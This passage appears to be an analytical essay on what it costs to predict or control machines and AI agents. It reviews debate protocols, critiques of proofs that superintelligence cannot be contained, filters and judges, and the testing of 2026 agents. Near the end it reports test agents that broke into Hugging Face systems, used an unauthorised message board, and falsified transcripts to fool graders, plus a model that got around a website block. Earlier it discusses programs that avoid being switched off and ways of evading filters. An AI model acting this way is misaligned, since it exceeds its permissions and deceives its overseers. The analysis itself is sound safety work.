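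The bound sets a minimum on information, but not on computation or money. As Touchette and Lloyd say, limiting uncertainty is necessary for control but not sufficient. For example, the position of a car wedged against a tree is very certain, but the driver has not controlled the car. The minimum can also be much smaller than a full description of the machine. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) extends this approach to chaotic systems with very many variables, and applies it to reducing drag in a turbulent flow by using devices at the wall.

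### Finding the best way to control a machine

Even if good control is possible, working out how to achieve it can take a lot of computation. The standard model for this problem is a Markov decision process. A machine has *n* possible states, and at every step the controller chooses one of *m* actions and incurs a penalty. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the machine's next state. The goal is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that minimizes the expected total penalty.

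Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, found that the difficulty depends heavily on what the controller can see. Blondel and Tsitsiklis (2000), in *A survey of computational complexity results in systems and control*, collect this and later results:

| What the controller sees | How hard it is to find the best policy |
|---|---|
| The exact state | In P, so an efficient method exists |
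| Nothing, for *n* steps | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, for *n* steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state, with no final step | No program can solve every case |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check quickly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, however long the calculation takes. The hardest problems in each class are called complete. Most computer scientists think these problems have no fast general solution, although nobody has proved this.

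A controller that sees the exact state can work backward from the last step, which takes about *T* · *m* · *n*² operations for *T* steps. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, that is a billion operations, or about a second on the server in the earlier Rule 30 example. A controller that sees only part of the state may have to consider its whole history of observations. If each observation has two possible values, there are about a thousand possible histories after ten steps and about a million after twenty.

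Full observation isn't enough if the machine is large. A machine with 40 on-off switches has about a trillion states, and the same calculation would take the server about 38 billion years. For some networks of queues, which have a short description but a huge number of states, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that every exact general method takes exponential time. But some control problems have shortcuts. In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines, and each one changes state only when the gambler plays it. The number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of machines, yet John Gittins found an efficient way to choose the best one to play next. If the idle machines can also change state, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

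These theorems are worst-case results, and they concern only the best policy. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of partly visible machine, efficient methods are unlikely to guarantee even a nearly optimal policy. But the cost test requires neither the best policy nor a guarantee of being close to it. Most thermostats, for example, are worth their price, though none of them solves a Markov decision process.

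### Restricting a machine or building in a guarantee

An observer can avoid much of this computation by restricting what the machine can affect. Suppose a company gives a trading program an account with $1,000 and no ability to borrow. The program can't lose more than $1,000 whatever it does, so the company doesn't have to study its strategy. But the company gives up the profit the program could have made with a larger account. The restriction also protects the company only if the program has no other way to do harm, such as sending false prices to other traders.

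Engineers can also build a machine so that a property holds by design. At a crossroads, a single switch can send power to either the north–south green light or the east–west one, so they can't both be green, however complicated the program that moves the switch. Programmers similarly prove that a property holds at the start and that every possible step preserves it, so it always holds. This is how we know that Rule 110 never creates the pattern 01010. Programmers can also build machines that are certain to halt.

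Proofs about large programs take a lot of work. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, though it doesn't have to be repeated for each installation. It also assumes that the hardware works and covers only what the specification says. Neural networks are even harder to verify, because their behaviour comes from training rather than from steps written by a programmer. It is usually easier to prove something about the ordinary software around a network, such as which files it lets the network change.

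### Checking instead of producing

For some tasks, checking an answer takes far less computation than finding it. In 2020, researchers used about 2,700 years of processor time to find the two prime factors of a 250-digit number. Anyone with a computer can multiply the factors and confirm the answer almost instantly. Observers who use only outputs that pass a check can control which outputs they rely on without predicting what the machine will produce.

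This method takes extra runs and checks because some outputs are rejected. If one output in ten is good, the observer needs about ten runs and ten checks for each good one. Mistakes in checking also matter more when good outputs are rare. If the check passes every good output and 1% of the bad ones, about one accepted output in 12 will be bad. That share could be much higher if the machine searches for bad outputs that pass the check.

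In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a way for people to judge claims that are too complicated to check directly. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, taking turns to make short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The three researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

The argument for debate uses the complexity classes above. A judge limited to quick calculations can settle the problems in P without help. If one adviser supplies a proof, the judge can also check a "yes" answer to any problem in NP. If two debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE.

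Suppose, for example, somebody claims that White can force a win in a board game within ten moves, counting both players' moves, with 20 legal moves at every turn. A judge who examined every line of play would have to look at about ten trillion final positions. In a debate, one AI defends the claim by playing White and another attacks it by playing Black. If the claim is true, White has a winning answer to everything Black tries, and if it is false, Black can always avoid losing within those ten moves. The judge needs to look only at the final position of the one game they play. Every problem in PSPACE can take the form of a game like this.

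The judge has little work to do because the debaters do the searching, and perfect play may require them to search the trillions of positions that the judge avoided. In an early experiment, Irving and colleagues used a simple image classifier as the judge and let two debating programs choose which pixels of a handwritten digit it saw. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy was 88.9%, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random. This shows that debate can help a weak judge on a small task, but the debaters didn't have to construct long arguments.

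*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described how a dishonest debater can use a long argument to break a false claim into so many parts that the honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) offers a partial solution. One AI divides its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent estimates the probability that each is true. The first AI then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. This lets the opponent express doubt about the whole argument without locating the mistake. An honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses, under stability assumptions which roughly require that the answer not depend on tiny changes in these probabilities.

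The judge's time may be a smaller problem. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of bits a judge must inspect can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the problem's size. But these theorems assume that the debaters follow good strategies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists what else a developer would have to establish, including that training has made the system good at debate, that the system stays honest after release and that its users can tolerate some mistakes.

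### Slow operators and machines that resist

Feedback works only if the correction arrives in time. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people might lose effective control of their machines simply by being slow. He compared the operator to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop the car. He also thought that automatic programming would leave designers and operators without a real understanding of how a machine reached its conclusions during the period when they might still be able to intervene.

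A delay between measurement and correction can make control fail. In the logistic map, a measurement error of 0.0001 near the fixed point grows 1.9-fold at every step, reaching about 0.009 after seven steps. Changes of up to 0.05 in *r* can correct errors only up to about 0.005, so a correction that arrives seven steps after the measurement is too late. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) handles systems as fast as their controllers by calculating each correction one or more cycles ahead. Control at that speed therefore requires prediction, but only over the length of the delay.

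A slow operator can also leave the work to a fast controller. For example, a circuit breaker cuts off a household's electric current in a fraction of a second when it gets too high, so nobody has to watch it. The operator still has to choose the right threshold beforehand. Wiener similarly advised that if a machine is too fast to interrupt, we should be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want.

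Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to play better than he did, replied to Wiener in *Science* later in 1960. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and can't produce anything that people didn't put in, because any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is true of a deterministic machine in one sense, since its program and inputs fix its output. But it doesn't answer Wiener's point about speed, which doesn't depend on the machine having a will. Nor does it show that programmers foresee what follows from their rules, and Samuel himself could not have foreseen every move his program made.

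A more serious doubt is that a machine with aims, unlike the weather, may resist correction. In Ashby's table, the controller succeeds because it sees the disturbance before choosing a response. If the machine chose the disturbance after seeing the response, it could produce any outcome it liked, and the controller's three responses would be useless. A machine could also disable the controls, or hide its state from the controller's sensors, which would reduce *I* in Touchette and Lloyd's bound. An observer who measures how difficult a machine is to control before it can do any of this may therefore underestimate the difficulty once it can.

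Resistance can also protect people from being controlled. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that agents with fast feedback can cancel out the influence of a much more intelligent outsider, unless the outsider can disable them or keep intervening. If someone tried to steer a population with a single intervention, millions of people would notice the results and adjust.

Wiener saw a conflict between a machine's intelligence and its obedience. He compared the machine to a slave whose owner wants him to be both clever and submissive, and wrote that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." The conflict can arise even if the machine has no will in Samuel's sense. If a program searches for the most effective way to reach a goal, and being switched off would prevent it from getting there, it may find a plan that includes avoiding being switched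 off.

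## Proofs that advanced AI cannot be controlled, and what they prove

A machine that resists correction is harder to control, but an observer with enough resources may still control it. Several writers claim that complete control of a sufficiently advanced AI is mathematically impossible, whatever the observer's resources. Most of their proofs start from the halting problem, which no program can solve for every machine and input.

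How much such a proof matters to the owner of a particular AI system depends on whether it concerns every program or that particular one, whether it allows unlimited time, and whether it requires certainty or only a high probability of success. It also depends on whether the proof is about checking a finished system or building one to have the desired property.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to almost everything a program might do. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. For each such property, no program can correctly determine in every case whether a given program has it. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

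Suppose, for example, that a tester could recognise every program that squares whole numbers. Someone who wanted to know whether machine M halts on input *x* could write this program and give it to the tester:

1. Read a number *i* and set it aside.
2. Run M on *x* and ignore the result.
3. Output *i*².

If M halts on *x*, the program squares every number it receives. If M runs forever, the program never reaches step 3 and outputs nothing. The tester's verdict would therefore settle whether M halts, which no program can do in every case. For a different property, step 3 becomes a program that has that property. (If a program that never outputs anything already has it, step 3 needs a program that lacks it, and the two verdicts swap.)

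The theorem doesn't apply to properties of how a program is written. For example, anyone can check whether a Turing machine has at most 100 states by counting them.

### A perfect harm-checker

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. In their model, a superintelligence is a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world. A perfect harm-checker would output "true" if running R on D would harm people and "false" if it wouldn't. A controller could use it to block every harmful run and allow all others.

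The proof that no such checker exists uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes any Turing machine T and any input I. It runs T on I and, if T halts, runs a procedure that harms people. Running T does no harm in itself, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T halts on I, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem.

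To connect HaltHarm with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that a superintelligent program can simulate any Turing machine on any input and can perform at least one explicitly harmful operation.

The proof rules out less than the paper's title suggests. Under the paper's definition, a machine is containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and "allows it otherwise". Keeping every machine switched off prevents all harm but fails this definition, because it also blocks harmless runs. A checker that rejects any program containing a harmful procedure also prevents harm but fails the definition, because some of those programs would never reach the procedure. Such a checker would reject HaltHarm at once, without working out whether T halts. The theorem establishes that any checker that handles all programs and never lets harm through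 must sometimes block something harmless. It doesn't measure how much useful work would be blocked.

Like Turing's proof, this one sets no time limit, so it doesn't rule out checking HaltHarm's first billion steps on a copy with the harmful procedure disabled. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of longer runs with busy beavers. The busy beaver for *n* states is the machine that leaves the most symbols among all *n*-state Turing machines that start on a blank tape and eventually halt. When they wrote, the best five-state candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether about 40 other machines ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished proving that this candidate is the five-state busy beaver. The proof covers all of the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines, although no single method works for every *n*.

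Six-state machines are much harder to analyze. One found in 2010 halts only after more than 10 to the power 36,534 steps, so nobody could learn that it halts by running it one step at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence would be harder still to inspect. That may be true, but size alone doesn't establish it, since a program with a million states is very easy to predict if it just prints one letter in each.

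They also accept that approximate methods exist, and that in the best case an observer would still have a small but positive error rate. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how much harm an error could cause. If one approved program in a million causes $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 per program, which many companies would accept. But if an error could kill everyone, a rate of one in a million may be far too high.

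*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, makes two objections. First, Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Second, developers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. People can likewise carry out any program with pencil and paper, but they choose what to do for reasons.

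The objection about particular programs defeats the claim that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The other objection is weaker now that many AI systems write and run new code. But a program that an AI writes to sort a spreadsheet isn't arbitrary, and its operator can give it a time limit. CSER adds that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice, which it regards as a great potential source of risk.

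The Max Planck Society publicized the theorem under the headline *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which is a claim about all control. The article itself reports the narrower result that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would do harm.

### From irreducibility to inevitable misalignment

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, bring in computational irreducibility. The journal *PNAS Nexus* published a shorter version by the same four researchers, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). Their subject is alignment, which means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. The argument runs as follows:

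1. An AI with general intelligence must be computationally universal.
2. By Turing's theorem, and by Gödel's theorem that any consistent system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, such an AI will behave in undecidable and irreducible ways.
3. Nobody can fully predict or control behaviour of this kind.
4. Any system that constrains the AI has the same limits, so adding more controllers doesn't help.

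They conclude that perfect alignment is unattainable.

The preprint's formal proof is about whether an AI agent converges, meaning its outputs eventually settle. For any Turing machine M and input *x*, one can build an agent that simulates M on *x*, alternating between two answers while M is running and sticking to one answer after M halts. Anyone who could always determine whether an agent converges could therefore solve the halting problem.

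This is correct, but whether a program converges doesn't determine whether it is aligned. A thermostat can switch the heating on and off for years without converging and still work exactly as its owner wants, while a program that settles on a harmful answer has converged. The proof also has the same limits as the HaltHarm proof, since it concerns every agent over unlimited time, and its hard cases are agents built to imitate a Turing machine.

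The second and third steps of the argument are also doubtful. A laptop with enough memory is universal, but it is easy to predict when it is running a clock. Irreducible behaviour can also be controllable. Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, an observer can hold its centre cell at 0 with one comparison per step.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues contrast general intelligence with systems restricted to Presburger arithmetic, a theory of whole numbers that has addition but no multiplication. They call such systems predictable, and a program can indeed decide every statement in the theory. But in 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that, for some statements of length *n*, any such program needs at least 2 to the power 2^(*cn*) steps, where *c* is a positive constant. Answering a decidable question can therefore take an impractical amount of computation. It's also possible for a problem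 to be undecidable in general but easy in the cases an observer cares about.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that if misalignment is inevitable, people should make use of it. Developers would build many AI agents with different goals, such as producing the best outcomes, following rules, finding the truth or exploring new ideas. The agents would cooperate where their goals overlapped and hold each other back where they didn't, so that none could dominate. They call this "agentic neurodivergence" and compare it to an ecosystem. There would be no central controller, because it would be another agent that nobody could fully control.

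The proposal is hard to reconcile with the proof. It relies on people and rival AIs to steer an AI's behaviour, which the proof makes impossible, according to the preprint. If the proof rules out only guaranteed steering, rival AIs can still help, but so can ordinary safeguards. The researchers also predict that AI probably won't develop ambitions to harm people, although they call its behaviour unpredictable.

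### Ten debates between language models

To test the proposal, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues had large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, debate ten ethical questions on topics including euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of natural resources. Some participants acted as provocateurs, arguing for contrary or extreme positions to see whether the others would change their opinions. A human expert in AI ethics played this role in the group of models the researchers call proprietary, and two of the models played it in the group of open models. The participants took turns, and a debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitive turns in a row or 45 minutes. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

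The researchers gave each comment a stability score. Its closeness in meaning to the recent discussion counted for 40%, and changes in complexity and emotional tone since the same speaker's previous comment counted for 30% each. A fall below a threshold counted as a change of opinion. The preprint gives these results:

| | Proprietary models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Provocateurs | one human | two AI models |
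| Largest number of distinct clusters of meaning | 5 | more than 12 |
| Change in meaning between consecutive comments, from 0 to 1 | mostly below 0.4 | up to 1.0 |
| Opinion changes linked to provocateurs, per model and topic | 1–2 | up to 3–5 |
| Agreements minus disagreements | 123 | 90 |

The researchers conclude that the open models' greater variety makes a group of AI systems more resilient. But the two groups differed in their models, in the number of provocateurs and in whether a provocateur was human, so it's impossible to tell which difference mattered. The preprint also lists different models in different sections and classifies LLaMA as proprietary, although its developer, Meta, lets people download it.

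The threshold is another weakness. For each topic, the researchers set it at the median score minus half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, but never below 0.3 or above 0.7. If the scores are spread symmetrically around the median, this formula gives the 25th percentile. A quarter of the comments then fall below the threshold no matter how steady the debate was, unless one of the limits applies.

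A more basic problem is that the debates contained no harmful action for the other models to prevent. The wide range of opinions shows that models can disagree in conversation, but not that their disagreement would stop one of them from doing damage. The open group's results are also some evidence against the proposal. Its provocateurs made a higher proportion of comments classed as very risky or harmful to humans, and two of the other models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with them. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*, an article about the journal version, points out that nobody has tested whether the idea extends to AI that controls infrastructure or makes medical decisions.

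The experiment has no bearing on the theorem either, because no number of comments could confirm or refute a claim about every program over unlimited time. If anything, it shows that developers have some control. The proprietary models mostly kept their positions when provoked, and the preprint concludes that their built-in restrictions effectively prevent others from steering them.

### Would separate systems fail separately?

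In favour of variety, the preprint also claims that the probability of all agents turning harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows. The main text of the journal version omits this claim. It is true if the agents' failures are independent, because if each of *n* agents turns harmful with probability *p*, whatever the others do, the probability that they all do is *p* to the power *n*.

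Giving the agents unrelated goals doesn't make their failures independent, because one cause may affect them all. In the table below, every agent has a 10% chance of failing. The third column assumes that there is a 2% chance of a shared cause, such as a flaw in training data they all used, making them all fail together, and that any other failures are independent.

| Number of agents | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause | At least one fails, if independent |
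|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 19% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 2% | 41% |
| 20 | about 1 in 100 billion billion | 2% | 88% |

With the shared cause, adding agents never reduces the risk below 2%. The last column applies if a single harmful agent can do its damage before the others stop it, in which case each additional agent increases the danger.

The preprint's own findings count against the models' independence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models may have resembled each other because of shared biases in the training data, and that some may have agreed more than others because of overlapping sources or similar designs. The open models changed their opinions in response to the provocateurs, so a failure in one could spread. Agents with different goals may also have the same reason to resist being switched off.

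### Does alignment require prediction?

In his writing on AI since 2023, Wolfram has argued that the more fully an AI uses its computing power, the more irreducible its behaviour will be, and that no finite set of rules will exclude every unwelcome surprise. In his view, people can restrict an AI to what they can foresee, but they then give up much of what computation could do for them.

This is closer to the cost test than the halting proofs are, because it applies to particular machines running for limited periods. But it's a conjecture, and it concerns surprises of every kind. An owner who wants to exclude only a few outcomes may still be able to do so without giving up much.

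Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum claim that alignment presupposes prediction, which would mean that nobody can align an AI that nobody can predict. The claim is plausible if prediction means knowing that the AI will stay within acceptable limits, but not if it means knowing exactly what the AI will do. Someone who sorts a million names by computer doesn't know which name will come out in 500,000th place, but can be sure that the list will be in order. Irreducibility is an obstacle to knowing the details in advance, but it needn't prevent anyone from knowing that the result will have a particular property.

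The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that developers can never have adequate evidence that a language model is aligned. A model may face vastly more situations than anyone could test, and one that behaves well in tests could still behave badly elsewhere in countless ways.

The number of possible situations matters less than it seems, for the same reason that a pollster doesn't need ten times as many interviews in a country with ten times as many people. If a model passes a million tests picked at random from the situations it will actually face, we can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about three times in a million, however many situations are possible. At a billion uses a day, it could still fail about 3,000 times daily.

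The estimate no longer holds if the situations the model faces change, or if it behaves differently when it detects a test. So Arvan is right that testing can't provide certainty, and right to worry about situations unlike the tests. His argument is much weaker if an owner needs only a low failure rate in familiar conditions.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the June preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the impossibility claim to AI systems that change their own code. He defines a genuine AGI as a computationally universal system capable of open-ended self-modification. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of such a system while being infallible, covering every case and finishing in a practical amount of time.

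For a fixed program with unlimited inputs, he relies on Rice's and Gödel's theorems. Real computers are finite, so he also uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the statements of a standard logical language that are true of every finite structure. A finite structure can be a table that records what a Turing machine does at each step. The statement "this table is not a complete record of machine M running until it halts" is true of every finite table exactly when M never halts. Finding a run that halts refutes the statement, but no general method can confirm it for every M that runs forever.

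Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a program can always check one particular finite structure, though the check may take an impractical amount of computation. But he argues that an AGI's owner needs a guarantee for every configuration the system might turn itself into.

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a rule that turns each version of a program into the next. No algorithm can determine in every case whether a safe version will still be safe after its next change. For example, if a chatbot installs any update it receives, the safety of the next version depends on the update, and Rice's theorem rules out a test that judges every update correctly. He infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can be permanently certified as safe, and he calls such systems narrow AI. By this definition, a language model that outperformed people at every task would be narrow if its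 developers had stopped it from changing.

He also rejects using a second AI as a supervisor. In his view, any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself, and would need its own supervisor.

Both conclusions are too strong for systems designed with this problem in mind. Suppose a program rewrites its rain-forecasting method every night, but separate code that it can't alter keeps every forecast between 0% and 100%. Its behaviour can keep changing forever without breaking that guarantee. A supervisor can also be much simpler than the AI if the AI has to supply a proof that each change is safe, since checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. The supervisor would reject some safe changes for lack of a proof.

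Gumbau Mezquita discusses methods like these and says that each sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness. That is a fair description, but his theorems don't establish that the sacrifices are too great.

The main arguments compare as follows on the four questions:

| Argument | Which programs | Time | Standard | Means of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | every program | unlimited | no mistakes | checking a given program |
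| Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues | every agent | unlimited | no mistakes | checking a given agent |
| Gumbau Mezquita | every self-modifying program | unlimited | no mistakes | checking before each change |
| Wolfram | most powerful machines, by conjecture | limited | no surprises | rules set in advance |
| Arvan | a particular trained model | limited | certainty about untested situations | testing |

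### Building in the guarantee

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no program can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But instead of starting with an arbitrary AI, developers can start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They can build an unlimited number of systems this way, all guaranteed to have the property. The paper was published in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

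Their main example is halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of simple operations, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. An AI agent that runs a network in a loop has no such guarantee, because the network may never produce the output that ends the loop. A developer can restore the guarantee with a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps.

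If a network always halts and its inputs have a fixed length, a program could in principle check every possible input, but there are usually far too many.

Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each input and output and accepts or rejects the output. If the judge rejects it, the system gives a default answer that the judge accepts, so the final output always passes, whatever the network inside the system does. For example, a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat can't report 130% if the filter caps every estimate at 100%.

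This is a good answer to the proofs based on halting, but most of the difficulty with trained networks remains. As Melo and colleagues say, a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned. A program can do harm and then halt. A decidable question can also take too long to answer in practice. The preprint gives 2 to the power 80 steps as an example of a tractable limit on running time, but a computer performing a billion steps a second would need about 38 million years to reach it.

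The components of a trained network also guarantee very little about what it does. Additions and multiplications always finish, so the network does too, but whether it gives dangerous advice depends on the billions of numbers set in training. Melo and colleagues mention that a large network could pursue the intended goal during training and switch to another after release.

The filter avoids this problem only if somebody can write the judge. Limiting a probability to 100% takes one line of code, but nobody has written a program that recognises every harmful answer. Melo and colleagues call this the main practical difficulty. Developers can train another network to act as the judge, but its mistakes on untested inputs are as uncertain as those of the network it judges. People can also get around a judge by disguising a forbidden request as an acceptable one and translating the answer back.

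A judge that looks at one output at a time may also miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose a bank's filter blocks any transfer above $1,000. An agent could still empty a $9,000 account with ten transfers of $900. The bank can fix this by having the filter keep a running total, because it knows what to add up. Nobody yet knows what a filter should count to catch a chatbot that manipulates a lonely user over months of friendly messages.

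## Applying the test to the AI agents of 2026

The impossibility theorems don't settle whether a particular AI agent is worth predicting or controlling for a particular observer. To apply the test, the observer needs to know how the agent works and what resources each method requires. A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. An agent is a language model that uses tools such as a web browser in a loop, reading the result of each action before choosing the next.

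Much of the best evidence comes from a single incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published a good deal about what the agents did and how OpenAI stopped them.

### Replaying a model

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and ordinary software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token (temperature 0), or keep it and save the random numbers. Either way, a developer who holds the weights should be able to predict a run by giving a copy of the model the same input and any saved random numbers, using as much computation as the original run.

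On ordinary servers, a language model often gives different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test with the open model Qwen3-235B. The researchers entered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and stopped each reply after 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for those that follow, so one difference can change the rest of the reply.

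The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds the numbers used to compute each reply. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025), by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, also names varying batch sizes as the largest cause.

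The server is still deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests. A single user can't see the other requests, so the obstacle to prediction is missing information, not computational irreducibility. Outsiders facing Turing's hidden program had the same obstacle.

Thinking Machines got 1,000 identical replies by making the server add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with the fix, which the company had not tried hard to optimise. If the same ratio applied to the cost of a $40 agent run, a repeatable run would cost about $65. An exact prediction would then add about $90, with $65 going to the copy and $25 to making the original repeatable.

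Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because a copy of the agent also needs the same web pages, files and messages. A developer can save these and replay a past run, which may help explain an accident. But the developer can't run a copy ahead of the agent on pages that don't exist yet, such as tomorrow's news.

If the task is self-contained, such as building a spreadsheet from files the developer already has, the developer can predict exactly what the agent will do by running a copy of it, but there is little reason to. The copy will already have produced the spreadsheet, so it makes more sense to check and use that than to run the agent again.

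### Estimating how often an agent fails

Most observers need only a failure rate, which they can estimate from test runs without access to the model's weights. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model since November 2026, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Suppose an agent using this model writes a million tokens per run, so that each run costs $40, ignoring the charge for input. A company plans to use the agent 1,000 times and first tests it on randomly chosen tasks of the same kind.

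If the agent failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be 0.99 to the power 300, or about 4.9%. After 300 clean runs, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%. To get a limit a hundred times lower, the company needs a hundred times as many clean runs:

| Highest failure rate left open | Clean runs needed | Price of the runs | Expected loss over 1,000 uses at that rate, if a failure costs $200 | The same, if a failure costs $5 million |
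|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $12,000 | $2,000 | $50 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $1.2 million | $20 | $500,000 |

Suppose each failure is a wrong hotel booking that costs $200. At a 1% failure rate, the 300 runs cost six times as much as all the failures they could prevent. The company would do better with a small test that catches a really bad agent. Fifty runs cost $2,000 and, if none fails, show that the failure rate is probably below about 6%.

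If an agent wipes a client's records and each such failure costs $5 million, the expected loss could still be as high as $50 million after 300 clean runs. Spending $1.2 million on 30,000 runs is then worth it, provided the company would stop using the agent if the result were bad. Another hundredfold increase would be a waste, since the company would spend $120 million to guard against an expected loss of at most $500,000.

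A run counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model got around a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI model marking the task accepted some of the answers and rejected others, but didn't consistently flag the unauthorised download. If a checker catches only half of all failures, 300 apparently clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 2%, not 1%.

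Testers can get more from the same budget if they know where failures are likely. The agents in the July incident were attempting a set of 898 hacking exercises called ExploitGym, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on an unauthorised message board were among those 198. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join in. If all failures came from the hardest 22% of tasks, 300 clean runs on those tasks alone would put an upper bound of about 0.22% on the overall failure rate, for the same $12,000. But this bound depends on testers being right about where failures occur, and a new kind of failure may turn up among the easy tasks.

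### Whether agents behave the same way in tests

These estimates also assume that the agent behaves in use as it did in testing, even if it can tell the two apart. The July agents knew that they were taking a test. To pass an ExploitGym exercise, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents read the published paper and code behind the exercises and reasoned at length about how the grader would judge them. They concluded that it would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not.

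The agents also tried to deceive the grader they imagined. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with help from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI found no case in which such tampering changed the logs that its own graders and monitors read.

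This is good evidence that models can act on beliefs about how a test is marked, but weaker evidence about how often a model can tell a disguised test from a real job, because ExploitGym is obviously a test.

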